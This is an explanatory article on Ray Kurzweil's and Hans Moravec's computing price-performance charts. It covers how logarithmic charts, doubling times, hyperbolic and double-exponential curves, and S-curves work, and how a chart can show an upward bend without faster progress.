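# Kurzweil's price-performance curves and what bends in logarithmic charts show

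## What Kurzweil plotted and how a logarithmic chart is read

Since the late 1990s, Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, has published a chart of how much computing a fixed sum of money buys. The chart begins around 1900, and each point represents one calculator or computer. The horizontal axis shows the machine's year, and the vertical axis shows its price-performance, the number of calculations per second that $1,000 worth of the machine could perform. The points rise so far over the century that Kurzweil uses a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances represent equal ratios. He finds that the points bend upward even on this axis, and he takes the bend as evidence that progress in computing is itself speeding up.

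In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil also extended the curve into the future. He predicted that 1,000 dollars would buy the raw calculating capacity of one human brain around 2023 and that of all human brains around 2049. Such dates depend on how steep the line is and whether it is getting steeper.

### The machines and the five paradigms

Each machine's value on the chart is its speed divided by its inflation-adjusted price in thousands of dollars. A machine that cost 500,000 dollars and performed 1,000 calculations per second would have a value of 2. Early machines were so slow and expensive that their values are small fractions. The formula Kurzweil fitted to his twentieth-century data gives a hundred-thousandth of a calculation per second per 1,000 dollars in 1900, or about one calculation every 28 hours. For 2000, it gives about 2.5 billion calculations per second per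 1,000 dollars.

The 2001 version has 49 machines, which Kurzweil groups into five paradigms, his word for the successive technologies of computing:

- Electromechanical calculators come first. In a talk, Kurzweil (2007) pointed out the data-processing equipment of the 1890 United States census in the lower left corner of the chart.
- Relays, which are switches that an electric current opens and closes, follow. Kurzweil's example is a British wartime machine that he credits with breaking the German Enigma code.
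- The vacuum tube machines include the computer with which the broadcaster CBS predicted the election of Eisenhower.
- Separate transistors came next, in the computers of the first space launches.
- Integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip, make up the last group. Kurzweil's example is the personal computer on which he dictated the essay.

Kurzweil argues that growth within one paradigm follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up, and then slowing again as the technology nears its limits. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could make them no smaller, then switched to transistors, which work differently. In his account, long-term growth is therefore a series of S-curves. He attributes this growth to engineers using each generation of technology to design the next, which he calls the law of accelerating returns.

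### Versions of the chart

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, drew similar plots before Kurzweil did. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalled plotting the historical fall in the cost of computing for his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wanted to know when a $10,000 computer would reach 10 trillion operations per second, which was then his estimate for the human brain. The plot pointed to about 2020 or 2030.

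Moravec updated the work for his next book, *Robot*, with 150 computers from 1900 to 1997. His unit was millions of instructions per second (MIPS) per 1,000 dollars. In the caption, headed *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (1998), he wrote that exponential growth would appear as a straight line and that the upward curve meant something faster, "an accelerating rate of innovation". Moravec therefore published his reading of the bend as acceleration at about the time Kurzweil was preparing his own.

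Kurzweil wrote in *The Singularity is Near* (2005) that he had gathered his data during the 1990s. He wrote *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1998 and published it in 1999. The 2001 essay put the chart online, and the 2005 book printed it again under the title *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*, with a companion chart, *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, that extends the curve into the future.

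In his 2007 talk, Kurzweil put Moravec's chart next to his own and remarked that it had different computers but the same progression. However, Kurzweil's sources for the 2005 chart include Moravec's *Mind Children* and a file of Moravec's computer data, alongside chronologies of computing, magazine articles and museum pages. The two charts therefore do not rest on wholly separate data, which makes their agreement weaker support than it sounds.

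Many people know the chart from Steve Jurvetson, a venture capitalist who has shown and updated it for years. In a 2009 talk, Stanford eCorner's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology*, he explained that the coloured bands mark the five technologies and the dots mark the price-performance leaders of their day, with machines of worse price-performance falling below them. His *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023) adds recent chips used for AI, namely Nvidia's graphics processors and chips that Tesla and others designed specifically for neural networks. The updated chart covers an improvement of 10 billion billion times.

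In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil redrew the chart to show the best price-performance achieved from 1939 to 2023, measured in computations per second per 2023 dollar. He left out the older electromechanical devices to make the machines easier to compare, but added that approximate figures for them extend the trend back to at least the 1880s.

### Three years, two years, one year

Kurzweil expressed his central claim as a change in doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double at its current rate of growth. In the 2001 essay he wrote that computer speed per unit cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and that it was "now doubling every year". In the *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he said he had expected a straight line and "actually got another exponential".

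Kurzweil gives no starting date for the one-year doubling in the essay. A start in 1966, where the two-year period ends, is inconsistent with his own formula. Yearly doubling from 1966 to 2000 would multiply price-performance by about 17 billion, but the formula gives a factor of about 9 million, which is 23 doublings in 34 years, or one every 18 months. The doubling time in the formula shrinks smoothly, from about 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 in 1950 and 1.2 in 2000. The essay's three doubling times are best taken as round numbers for the beginning, middle and end of the century, as Kurzweil presents them in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book.

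Moravec's figures are close to these, but his two-year doubling period lasts until about 1980, while Kurzweil's ends in 1966. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec writes that computer power doubled every two years through the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every year by the late 1990s.

### The difference from Moore's law

Kurzweil's title makes it easy to confuse the chart with Moore's law, which is a narrower statement. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then director of research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor and later a co-founder of Intel, wrote a short article called "Cramming more components onto integrated circuits". He observed that the number of components on the most economical chip was doubling about every year. According to Wikipedia's *Moore's law*, he also speculated that a single chip might hold 65,000 components by 1975. That year he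 changed the doubling time to two years. Jurvetson describes the popular figure of 18 months, which Moore did not give, as a blend of the two predictions.

Moore counted components on a chip, while Kurzweil measures how much computing power a dollar buys, and the two can grow at different rates. According to Kurzweil, twice as many transistors fit on a chip every 24 months, and because the electrons then have less distance to travel, the circuits also run twice as fast. Computing power therefore quadruples in two years, which is equivalent to doubling every year. Price-performance could thus double every year while component counts doubled every two, as long as smaller circuits kept getting faster. Price-performance also reflects gains that a component count leaves out, such as those from pipelining, in which a processor begins one instruction before it has finished the last, and from caches,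 small fast memories that keep data close at hand.

Moore's law also covers a shorter period than Kurzweil's curves. It applies only to integrated circuits, which date from around 1958 and are the fifth of his paradigms. Kurzweil relied on this distinction in 2001 when he forecast that Moore's law would end by 2019 but that computing would keep growing through three-dimensional circuits or some other technology.

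### Reading the vertical axis

On an ordinary, or linear, chart, every centimetre of the vertical axis stands for the same amount, such as 100 units. On a logarithmic chart, every centimetre stands for multiplication by the same number. If the first centimetre goes from 1 to 10, the second goes from 10 to 100 and the third from 100 to 1,000. The horizontal axis, which shows time, is still linear, so many writers call the chart semi-log.

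The labels on the axis show how much each step multiplies the value. A major division on Moravec's chart is a factor of 1,000, and a tick on Jurvetson's is a factor of 100, so the same increase looks different on the two charts, and comparing them requires checking the labels. A logarithmic axis also has no zero, because each step down divides the value, and repeated division never reaches zero.

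A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles ten times reaches 1,024. The table gives the height of each value on two charts, both ten centimetres tall.

| Doublings | Value | Height on the linear chart | Height on the logarithmic chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 cm | 0 cm |
| 1 | 2 | 0.02 cm | 1 cm |
| 2 | 4 | 0.04 cm | 2 cm |
| 3 | 8 | 0.08 cm | 3 cm |
| 4 | 16 | 0.16 cm | 4 cm |
| 5 | 32 | 0.31 cm | 5 cm |
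| 6 | 64 | 0.63 cm | 6 cm |
| 7 | 128 | 1.25 cm | 7 cm |
| 8 | 256 | 2.50 cm | 8 cm |
| 9 | 512 | 5.00 cm | 9 cm |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10.00 cm | 10 cm |

On the linear chart, the first seven values lie within the bottom centimetre, where a reader could hardly tell them apart, and the last doubling takes up half the height of the page. On the logarithmic chart, every doubling adds one centimetre. If the doublings also come at equal intervals of time, the points form a straight line. A straight line on a logarithmic chart therefore shows exponential growth, which is growth with a constant doubling time.

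The same fact in symbols: if a quantity starts at P₀ and doubles every T years, then after t years it has reached

P = P₀ × 2^(t/T).

Taking logarithms to base ten turns the multiplication into addition:

log P = log P₀ + (0.301/T) × t,

where 0.301 is the logarithm of 2. This is the equation of a straight line with slope 0.301/T. A shorter doubling time gives a steeper line, and if T stays the same the slope does too.

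Slope therefore means something different on each chart. On a linear chart it is the amount added per year, in the quantity's own units. On a logarithmic chart it reflects the proportional growth rate, which is growth per year as a share of the current level. Kurzweil's Internet example shows the difference. During the 1980s the network grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years, and a decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million in two years. Both are fourfold increases, so they have the same height and slope on a logarithmic chart. On a linear chart the later rise is a thousand times taller, because the network added 60 million nodes rather than 60,000.

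Multiplying every value on a logarithmic chart by the same number moves the whole line up or down without changing its shape. Kurzweil's switch in 2024 from computing per 1,000 dollars to computing per dollar divided every value by 1,000. This lowered the curve by three powers of ten but could not by itself have straightened or bent it. A different choice of machines can change the shape, and so can a unit conversion that varies from year to year.

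### From slope to doubling time

A doubling time of T years multiplies a quantity each year by

yearly factor = 2^(1/T).

For T = 3, the factor is the cube root of 2, about 1.26, or growth of 26% a year. This is less than a third of 100% because growth compounds. The next table applies the formula to Kurzweil's three figures.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth per decade | Rise per decade on a logarithmic chart |
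|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 26% | about 10-fold | 1.0 powers of ten |
| 2 years | 41% | about 32-fold | 1.5 powers of ten |
| 1 year | 100% | 1,024-fold | 3.0 powers of ten |

The decade column shows how much the three rates differ. Early in the century, a buyer who waited ten years would have got about ten times as much computing power for the same money. During a decade of yearly doubling, the same wait would have brought about a thousand times as much. On the chart, the line for yearly doubling is three times as steep as the line for doubling every three years.

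The conversion also works in reverse. Ten doublings make a factor of almost exactly 1,000, so the doubling time is the number of years the line takes to rise a thousandfold, divided by ten. Moravec described his chart as rising a thousandfold every 20 years, and more recently every 10, which means the doubling time fell from two years to one. Jurvetson's improvement of 10 billion billion times amounts to about 63 doublings over 125 years, an average of one every two years.

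In an interview published by the Computer History Museum (2013), Kurzweil said that computers would be a billion times more powerful in 25 years. A billion is about 30 doublings, so the forecast implies a doubling every ten months, somewhat faster than the yearly doubling in his 2001 essay.

Small differences in doubling time can change forecasts by decades. A millionfold improvement takes 20 doublings, which is 60 years at the pace Kurzweil gives for the early twentieth century, 40 years at the mid-century pace and 20 years at the pace of the 1990s. If the doubling time is still shrinking, the improvement would take less than 20 years, so the forecast depends heavily on whether the line on the chart is really bending.

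Kurzweil has described the line in different ways. In a 1995 talk, later published as *Turing's Prophecy* (2001), he said that every calculator and computer since 1890 would make "an essentially straight line" on a logarithmic chart. By 2000 he was describing a curve. In the 2024 book he again describes "a roughly straight line", for a chart that starts in 1939. Jurvetson uses both descriptions in his 2023 post. He writes that a general capability such as computation tends to follow a pure exponential, but also that Kurzweil's curve is a double exponential, meaning that its rate of growth grows exponentially.

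Whether a straight line on a logarithmic chart shows acceleration depends on whether one measures the speed of progress by the absolute gain or by the proportional growth rate. When a quantity doubles repeatedly from 1 to 1,024, the first doubling adds 1 and the last adds 512, although the ratio never changes. Kurzweil is comparing absolute gains when he writes that it took ninety years to reach the first MIPS per 1,000 dollars and that by 2001 the world was adding another every day. Absolute gains increase under any constant doubling time. Moravec reserved the word "accelerating" for a line that curves upward on a logarithmic chart.

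## Why a changing doubling time bends the line

A line on a logarithmic chart curves upward exactly when the doubling time is shrinking. A few lines of calculus show why, and also show that two curves that look alike for a century can diverge widely over the next fifty years if their doubling times shrink in different ways.

### Slope and curvature

Let y stand for price-performance, t for time in years and dy/dt for the absolute gain per year. The slope of the natural logarithm of y is

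d(ln y)/dt = (dy/dt) / y = g(t).

The right-hand side is the proportional growth rate, g. If y is 200 and is gaining 20 a year, g is 0.10. Logarithms to base ten are natural logarithms divided by 2.303, so a chart bends in the same places with either kind.

A quantity that grows at a steady rate g doubles once e^(gT) equals 2, which gives the doubling time

T = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.693 / g.

A doubling time of three years corresponds to g = 0.231, which compounds to 26% over a year.

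The line's slope changes only when g changes, and its curvature is the rate of that change, dg/dt. The line bends upward when g rises and the doubling time shortens, and downward when g falls and the doubling time lengthens.

A line on a logarithmic chart can bend downward while the quantity keeps growing, and even while its absolute gains increase. Suppose a quantity goes from 100 to 200 in one year, from 200 to 400 in the next two years, and from 400 to 800 in the three years after that. Its line on a logarithmic chart gets flatter each time, but the quantity gains 100 a year in the first two periods and 133 a year in the third. In general, absolute gains keep rising, and the line on a linear chart keeps curving upward, as long as the doubling time lengthens by less than 0.69 years per year.

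*Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) argues that the term *doubling time* suits only exponential growth and is misleading for any other kind. Its example is a hyperbolic curve that takes 540 years to double from t = 1000 but only 40 years to double from t = 2000. If the growth rate at t = 1000 stayed constant, doubling would take about 750 years, but it happens sooner because growth speeds up along the way. Kurzweil's figures of three years, two years and one year can safely be used to describe the slope at different dates, but projecting any one of them forward while the line is still bending is misleading.

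### Two ways to get from three years to one

Kurzweil's three figures can be simplified to a doubling time of three years in 1900 and one year in 2000. A year in which the doubling time is three years contributes a third of a doubling, so the number of doublings over the century is the sum of 1/T for each year, where T is that year's doubling time in years. A constant doubling time of two years would give 50 doublings over the century.

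Suppose first that the doubling time falls by the same amount every year, so that T = 3 − 0.02t, with t counted from 1900. The number of doublings after t years is

N = 50 × ln(150 / (150 − t)),

which comes to about 55 by 2000. The average doubling time is still two years, but the fast years at the end add more doublings than the slow years at the start take away. In 2050, when t = 150, the doubling time reaches zero and the number of doublings becomes infinite. This is hyperbolic growth.

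Suppose instead that the doubling time falls by the same percentage every year. Going from three years to one over a century takes a fall of about 1.1% a year, and the number of doublings is

N = 30.3 × (3^(t/100) − 1),

or about 61 by 2000. The doubling time drops to four months by 2100 and to about six weeks by 2200, but it never reaches zero. Because the growth rate itself grows exponentially, this curve is a double exponential.

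| Year | Doublings at a constant 2 years | Doubling time, falling by 0.02 years a year | Doublings | Doubling time, falling by 1.1% a year | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0 | 3.00 years | 0 | 3.00 years | 0 |
| 1950 | 25 | 2.00 years | 20.3 | 1.73 years | 22.2 |
| 2000 | 50 | 1.00 year | 54.9 | 1.00 year | 60.7 |
| 2025 | 62.5 | 0.50 years | 89.6 | 0.76 years | 89.5 |
| 2040 | 70 | 0.20 years | 135.4 | 0.64 years | 110.9 |
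| 2049 | 74.5 | 0.02 years | 250.5 | 0.58 years | 125.6 |
| 2050 | 75 | 0 | infinite | 0.58 years | 127.3 |

By 2025, after 125 years, the hyperbolic curve and the double exponential have each risen by about 90 doublings. In 2049 the hyperbolic curve is doubling every week, while the double exponential is doubling every seven months.

Other curves fit the same two endpoints. *Discovering a Regularity* (2019), a study of eight centuries of small-arms technology, lists a "quadratic exponential", in which the growth rate rises by the same amount each year. Applied to Kurzweil's endpoints, that curve gives about 67 doublings in the century and a doubling time of nine months in 2050. A line can also be made of straight segments that meet at corners. The computer scientist Jim Gray described computing this way in *What Next?*, with performance per dollar doubling every 7 years before transistors,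 every 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985, and every year since. If the yearly doubling continued, there would be 50 doublings from 2000 to 2050. The quadratic exponential gives 58 for the same period, the double exponential 67, and the hyperbolic curve infinitely many.

Kurzweil fitted a double exponential to his data, with a growth rate that rises by about 1.2% a year. The bend has a large effect on his more distant forecasts. If the doubling time had stopped shrinking in 2000, $1,000 would buy the capacity of all human brains around 2068 rather than 2049, and that of a single brain around 2028 rather than 2023.

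### Telling the curves apart

Other plots can distinguish these curves in principle. In the simplest hyperbolic curve, y = C / (t* − t), the reciprocal 1/y falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the date t*. *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* (2015) uses this property to identify hyperbolic growth. The doubling time falls in a straight line for the hyperbolic curve in the worked example, and along a curve that flattens out above zero for the double exponential.

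*Finite-Time Singularity Signature of Hyperinflation*, which studies runaway prices, finds that growth towards an infinite value at a finite date is essentially indistinguishable from a double exponential until very close to that date. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) noted that the middle stretch of one of his hyperbolic curves "might be mistaken for exponential".

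World population shows how extrapolating a shrinking doubling time can go wrong. In the simplified history in Slate Star Codex Abridged's *1960*, population doubles in 1,000 years, then 500, then 250, then 125. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into 2,000 years. The scientist Heinz von Foerster fitted a similar curve to actual population figures and got an infinite population in 2026. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* fitted a related curve and got 2078, but warned that the date was not very reliable. Population had already left the hyperbolic path by then, in about 1970 according to *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009). One reason is that people cannot double their numbers much faster than once a generation, however productive their technology becomes.

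Researchers disagree about whether faster-than-exponential growth is common. Ed Felten, a computer scientist, wrote in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows super-exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied in a comment that population growth had risen over the long run from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, 0.1% and finally 1%. He agreed that growth rates could not keep rising indefinitely. His figures support super-exponential growth over a long but limited period, and an upward bend in a historical chart cannot show more than that.

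### Kurzweil's growth equations

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil offered a small mathematical model to explain the bend. It has two quantities that change over time: V, the computing power that a unit of money buys, and W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, because engineers use today's computers to design better ones:

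V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

dW/dt = c₁c₂W.

W has a constant growth rate, c₁c₂, so its line on a logarithmic chart is straight. Kurzweil calls this a "regular Moore's Law". The feedback between computers and knowledge, the core of his law of accelerating returns, therefore produces a constant doubling time.

To get the bend, Kurzweil adds the resources that society spends on computing, N, and assumes that they grow exponentially on their own, N = c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to all the computing power in use, the product of N and V:

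dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t) × W.

The growth rate of W is no longer constant but rises exponentially at the rate c₄, the same rate as spending. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* gives a solution in which W contains a true double exponential, an exponential inside an exponential. All of the upward bend comes from the growth in spending.

The 2001 essay sets up the same equations but prints a different solution. Its formula has the form (b^(ct))^(dt), which simplifies to b raised to a multiple of t². This is a quadratic exponential, whose growth rate rises linearly with time. Kurzweil instead calls it a double exponential, and Sandberg repeats both the formula and the label. The slip does not affect Kurzweil's forecasts, which come from the separate formula he fitted to the machines.

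However, the model is hard to reconcile with that formula. The growth rate in the formula rises by 1.2% a year, so spending on computing would have to grow at the same rate. The 2005 appendix puts the resources for computing at about a trillion dollars a year. At that rate of growth, spending would have been about 280 billion dollars in 1900, when the machines on the chart were electromechanical calculators. Spending must have grown far faster. The model can fit the data only if doubling the spending raises the growth rate of knowledge by much less than a factor of two.

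Sandberg raises a different objection, that it is unclear why spending should grow independently of knowledge. Better technology makes the economy richer, and a richer economy can spend more on computing. If N were proportional to W, the equation would become dW/dt = kW². Each doubling would then take half as long as the last, and W would become infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil's curve stays finite only because he leaves this feedback out.

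In Moravec's 1999 equations, the shape of the growth curve depends heavily on how knowledge is assumed to affect computing power. He first assumed that each new piece of knowledge (W) multiplies computing power (V), so that V = e^W. People adding knowledge at a steady pace would then produce exponential growth without any feedback from computers. If computers also add to knowledge in proportion to their power, computing power becomes infinite at a finite date. Moravec thought his first assumption was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. He tried weaker versions and found that the infinity disappeared only when computing power was proportional to knowledge, which is Kurzweil's assumption.

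### Where growth stays finite

The 2005 appendix reaches the double exponential by another route that does not rely on spending. Kurzweil argues there that a network with n users is worth about n × log n, because each user gains a little, but less than twice as much, when the network doubles in size. Applying this effect to knowledge gives

dW/dt = W + W ln W,

which also leads to a double exponential. Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of the Ethernet networking system, had put the value of a network at n², which Kurzweil considers too high. Knowledge growing in proportion to W² would become infinite at a finite date, so the choice between the two formulas for a network decides which future the equation predicts.

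Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the general condition. His paper concerns AI systems that help to build their successors, but the mathematics applies to any quantity A whose yearly gain is a function f of its current level. The time A needs to climb a small distance is that distance divided by the speed, f(A). The time to climb from a starting level A₀ to infinity is therefore the sum of all these small times:

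t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity.

If the sum is finite, A becomes infinite at a finite date. This happens when f(A) = A², where the sum is 1/A₀. The sum is infinite when f(A) = A, which gives exponential growth. It is also infinite when f(A) = A log A, even though A then follows a double exponential, which grows faster than an exponential.

Kurzweil's equation thus falls in a narrow zone between exponential and hyperbolic growth. Raising the logarithm in A log A to any power above 1, even 1.01, makes the sum finite again. Ord does not dismiss the zone for being narrow, because how narrow it looks depends on which family of equations one starts from. But Kurzweil's argument about networks would have to be almost exactly right for the equation to rule out an infinite value.

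Kurzweil rules out a hyperbolic curve mainly because he finds it hard to imagine infinite knowledge in a world with finite matter and energy. In 2001 he wrote that growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large", and in 2003 he repeated that double exponential growth does not lead to infinite rates of change. This physical argument is weaker than it looks as a way of choosing between curves. Sandberg and Ord both point out that a hyperbolic curve can describe a process well for a long time and then fail when some limit comes into play. Infinite computing power is impossible, so no hyperbolic curve can hold to the end, but one could still fit the twentieth-century data.

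Ord offers a stronger reason to expect finite growth. Each turn of a feedback loop takes some time, which he calls the generation time. Growth cannot become infinite at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. For computing, a turn of the loop includes designing a chip, manufacturing it and putting it to use. As long as those steps take some minimum time, the curve stays finite, however large the improvement from each generation.

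### How flattening curves can form a rising line

Kurzweil explains the historical curve itself as a chain of S-curves, one for each paradigm. The simplest S-curve, the logistic, is

y = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀))),

where M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and a the growth rate at the very beginning. Its proportional growth rate is a × (1 − y/M). At 10% of the ceiling, growth has lost a tenth of its original rate; at the midpoint it has lost half. A logistic curve therefore never bends upward on a logarithmic chart. It starts almost straight and flattens from there, and the upward half of the S appears only on a linear chart.

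A chain of such curves can bend upward even though each curve in it flattens. Suppose that each technology improves price-performance a thousandfold, or by ten doublings, before the next takes over. If each technology lasts 20 years, the overall line, or envelope, rises in waves around a straight line with an average doubling time of two years. If three successive technologies last 30, 20 and 10 years, the average doubling time falls from three years to two and then to one, so the envelope bends upward. It would also bend upward if each technology lasted equally long but brought a larger improvement than the one before.

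The type of growth depends on how paradigm lifetimes shrink. Kurzweil wrote that the time between paradigm shifts, across technology in general, was halving every decade. If each paradigm multiplied performance by the same factor, growth would be double exponential. If each paradigm instead lasted half as long as the previous one, say 30 years, then 15, then 7.5, infinitely many paradigms would fit into 60 years and growth would be hyperbolic.

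The lifetimes of computing paradigms have not been shrinking. By Kurzweil's dates, integrated circuits lasted about 60 years, from 1958 to 2019, and the four earlier paradigms together covered the roughly 70 years before that. Any upward bend late in the twentieth century must therefore have come mostly from faster improvement within a single paradigm.

The chain also needs a new paradigm to be ready each time the current one reaches its limits. In a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier on Edge, Kurzweil argued that the pressure to find a new paradigm grows as those limits become apparent. In the same reply, he accepted that transportation was resting at the top of an S-curve, and explained that communication had taken over many of its purposes. His explanation is reasonable, but it implies that a technology can reach its ceiling and stay there for a long time.

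### Modis's objection

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, objects to inferring unlimited growth from a chain of S-curves. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argues that the envelope of such a chain is itself a larger S-curve with its own ceiling. He gives the example of the stable chemical elements, which were discovered in four phases over three centuries that together formed one large S-curve. Italian railways spread in three waves that followed the same pattern.

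In Modis's scheme, the small curves last longest around the middle of the large one and are shorter towards both ends. Shrinking lifetimes could therefore be evidence of acceleration, as Kurzweil believes, or a sign that a mature technology is nearing exhaustion, as Modis believes.

An exponential curve and an S-curve are also hard to tell apart early on. Modis calculates that the exponential is only 15% above the S-curve when the S-curve has reached 13% of its ceiling. At the midpoint, where the growth rate has already halved, the exponential is twice as high. On a logarithmic chart that gap is the height of one doubling, which is easy to overlook when the chart covers dozens. Modis gives the example of cumulative oil production in the United States. An exponential fits the figures from 1859 to 1951 about as well as an S-curve does, and the two separate only after that.

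Modis's forecast for chips is less convincing than his general point. In 2012 he fitted an S-curve to the number of transistors in Intel's processors, but he required the curve to reach its ceiling by the late 2020s, so the fit could not have shown a later one. He based the date partly on Gordon Moore's expectation of three more generations of chips, which would raise the count by less than a factor of eight. Modis allowed that a new chain of S-curves might slowly begin around 2030.

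There is also evidence that not every slowdown means a ceiling is near. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) reviews long-term studies of many technologies and considers only the record-breaking performance of each period, rather than individual products or companies. Short stretches of these records can look like S-curves, but the long-term trends are exponential, with constant yearly rates of improvement. This is evidence against an early ceiling, but it doesn't support Kurzweil's upward bend, because a constant rate gives a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

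Kurzweil accepts that matter and energy can support only a finite amount of computing, but he doesn't expect that limit to constrain progress for a couple of centuries. He and Modis therefore disagree about how far away the limit is. Modis's limit for transistor counts allowed fewer than three further doublings after 2012. Kurzweil's forecast for 2049 requires about 45 doublings of price-performance after 2012, most of them from technologies that had yet to replace the flat silicon chip.

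## How a bend can appear without faster progress

A line on a logarithmic chart can bend upward even when every technology behind it improves at a steady rate. This can happen when the plotted number is a sum of several quantities, a price in dollars of changing value, or a score whose definition changed. A bend can also appear by chance.

### Mixtures and frontiers

Suppose a total consists of 1,000 units of one thing, growing 10% a year, and 1 unit of another, growing 60% a year. Each part makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but their total curves upward.

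| Year | Slow part | Fast part | Growth of the total over the next year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 10.0% | 7.2 years |
| 10 | 2,594 | 110 | 12.0% | 6.1 years |
| 18 | 5,560 | 4,722 | 33.0% | 2.4 years |
| 20 | 6,727 | 12,089 | 42.1% | 2.0 years |
| 30 | 17,449 | 1,329,228 | 59.4% | 1.5 years |

At first the fast part is too small to notice. The two parts are equal after about 18 years, and from then on the fast part dominates. If the parts have growth rates g₁ and g₂ and make up shares s₁ and s₂ of the total, the total's growth rate is the weighted average

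g = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂,

and when g₁ and g₂ are constant, it changes at the rate

dg/dt = s₁s₂(g₂ − g₁)².

The square is never negative, so a sum of steady exponentials can bend upward but never downward, a property called log-convexity. The bend is sharpest when the two shares are equal.

A chart of the best available technology shows the larger of the two values instead of their sum. Its line has a corner where the faster-improving technology overtakes the other. In the example, the best option's value doubles every 7.3 years until year 18 and every 1.5 years afterwards.

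Farmer and Lafond (2015) include a similar case in *How predictable is technological progress*, a study of 53 technologies. They compare solar modules, whose cost falls by about 10% a year, with a hypothetical energy source that costs a third as much in 2013 and never gets cheaper. Solar's expected cost falls below the alternative's after about 11 years. If a buyer always chose the cheaper source, their cost would stay flat until about 2024 and then fall by about 10% a year.

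After such a bend, buyers do get faster improvement, although neither technology has sped up. The bend still counts as evidence for Kurzweil, whose argument, as *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) notes, rests on the succession of technologies. But once the faster technology has taken over, the line is straight again, and it bends further only if another technology with a still higher growth rate overtakes that one.

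### A constant baseline

Adding a constant to an exponential has the same effect, because the constant is a part that grows at 0%. For example, if a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every two years, adding a baseline of 100 gives a total that grows from 101 to 132 in the first decade, to 1,124 in the second and to 32,868 in the third. The total's average doubling time falls from 26 years to 3.2 and then to 2.1. Subtracting the 100 gives a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

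The bend is an error if the baseline is an offset in the measurement, but if the baseline is a real part of the total, growth in the total does speed up. For example, if clerks in an office did a fixed number of sums by hand while its calculating machines improved at a steady rate, the office's total output would bend upward on a logarithmic chart.

If part of the price stays constant, the line bends the other way and flattens as the other costs fall. Farmer and Lafond give the example of electricity from coal, where fuel makes up about 40% of the cost and has not become cheaper over the long term. Even if everything else became free, a dollar would buy only about 2.5 times as much electricity.

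Computers have a milder version of this problem. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, studied the price and performance of 253 devices, from early calculators to personal computers. He noted that a Dell computer cost $809 in 2005, including $218 for the processor. The rest paid for the hard drive, software, case and other parts, which he thought were probably not getting cheaper as fast. If computing made up all of a 1965 machine's price but only a quarter of a 2005 machine's, leaving out the other parts would raise the measured price decline from 45% to 48% a year. A chart based on the price of whole machines therefore somewhat understates recent progress in computing itself.

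### Inflation

If prices are not corrected for inflation, a change in the inflation rate bends the line. Suppose computing per constant-value dollar improves by a steady 40% a year. With 7% inflation, the computing that a current dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.40/1.07, or 31% a year, and doubles every 2.58 years. With 2% inflation, it grows 37% a year and doubles every 2.19 years. A fall in inflation from 7% to 2% therefore looks like faster progress in computing. Someone with a fixed cash budget does benefit, but only because the dollar loses value more slowly.

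Kurzweil's chart avoids this error by using inflation-adjusted prices, but there is more than one way to adjust them. Nordhaus used both a general price index and wages. Adjusting by wages shows how many hours of work it takes to pay for a calculation. Between his machines of 1900–1939 and those of the 1940s, the cost of computing fell by 5.3% a year relative to prices and 9.6% a year relative to wages. Between the 1980s and the 1990s, both figures were 74.2%. (These are logarithmic rates, so 74.2% means that the cost halved about every 11 months.) The decline sped up greatly on either measure, but less so relative to wages.

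### A changed unit of performance

No single test of speed suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, so a chart that covers both must change its unit. Nordhaus rated machines up to about 1944 by how quickly they added. He rated later ones by instructions per second, or by formulas that also include memory and the length of the numbers a machine handles. He rated recent computers by benchmarks, which time a machine on a set of programs.

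A single change of unit with a faulty conversion moves all the later points up or down by the same factor. This puts a step in the line, and a smooth curve drawn through scattered points can turn the step into a bend. Repeated changes in the same direction change the line's slope. Suppose a chip's speed at 32-bit arithmetic doubles every two years, or five times in a decade. Over that decade, the chart switches to counting 16-bit operations and then 8-bit ones, and chips perform twice as many operations each time the numbers become half as long. The chart then shows seven doublings, one every 1.4 years. The extra gain is real for users whose work tolerates less exact numbers, as much of AI does, but not for those who need 32 bits.

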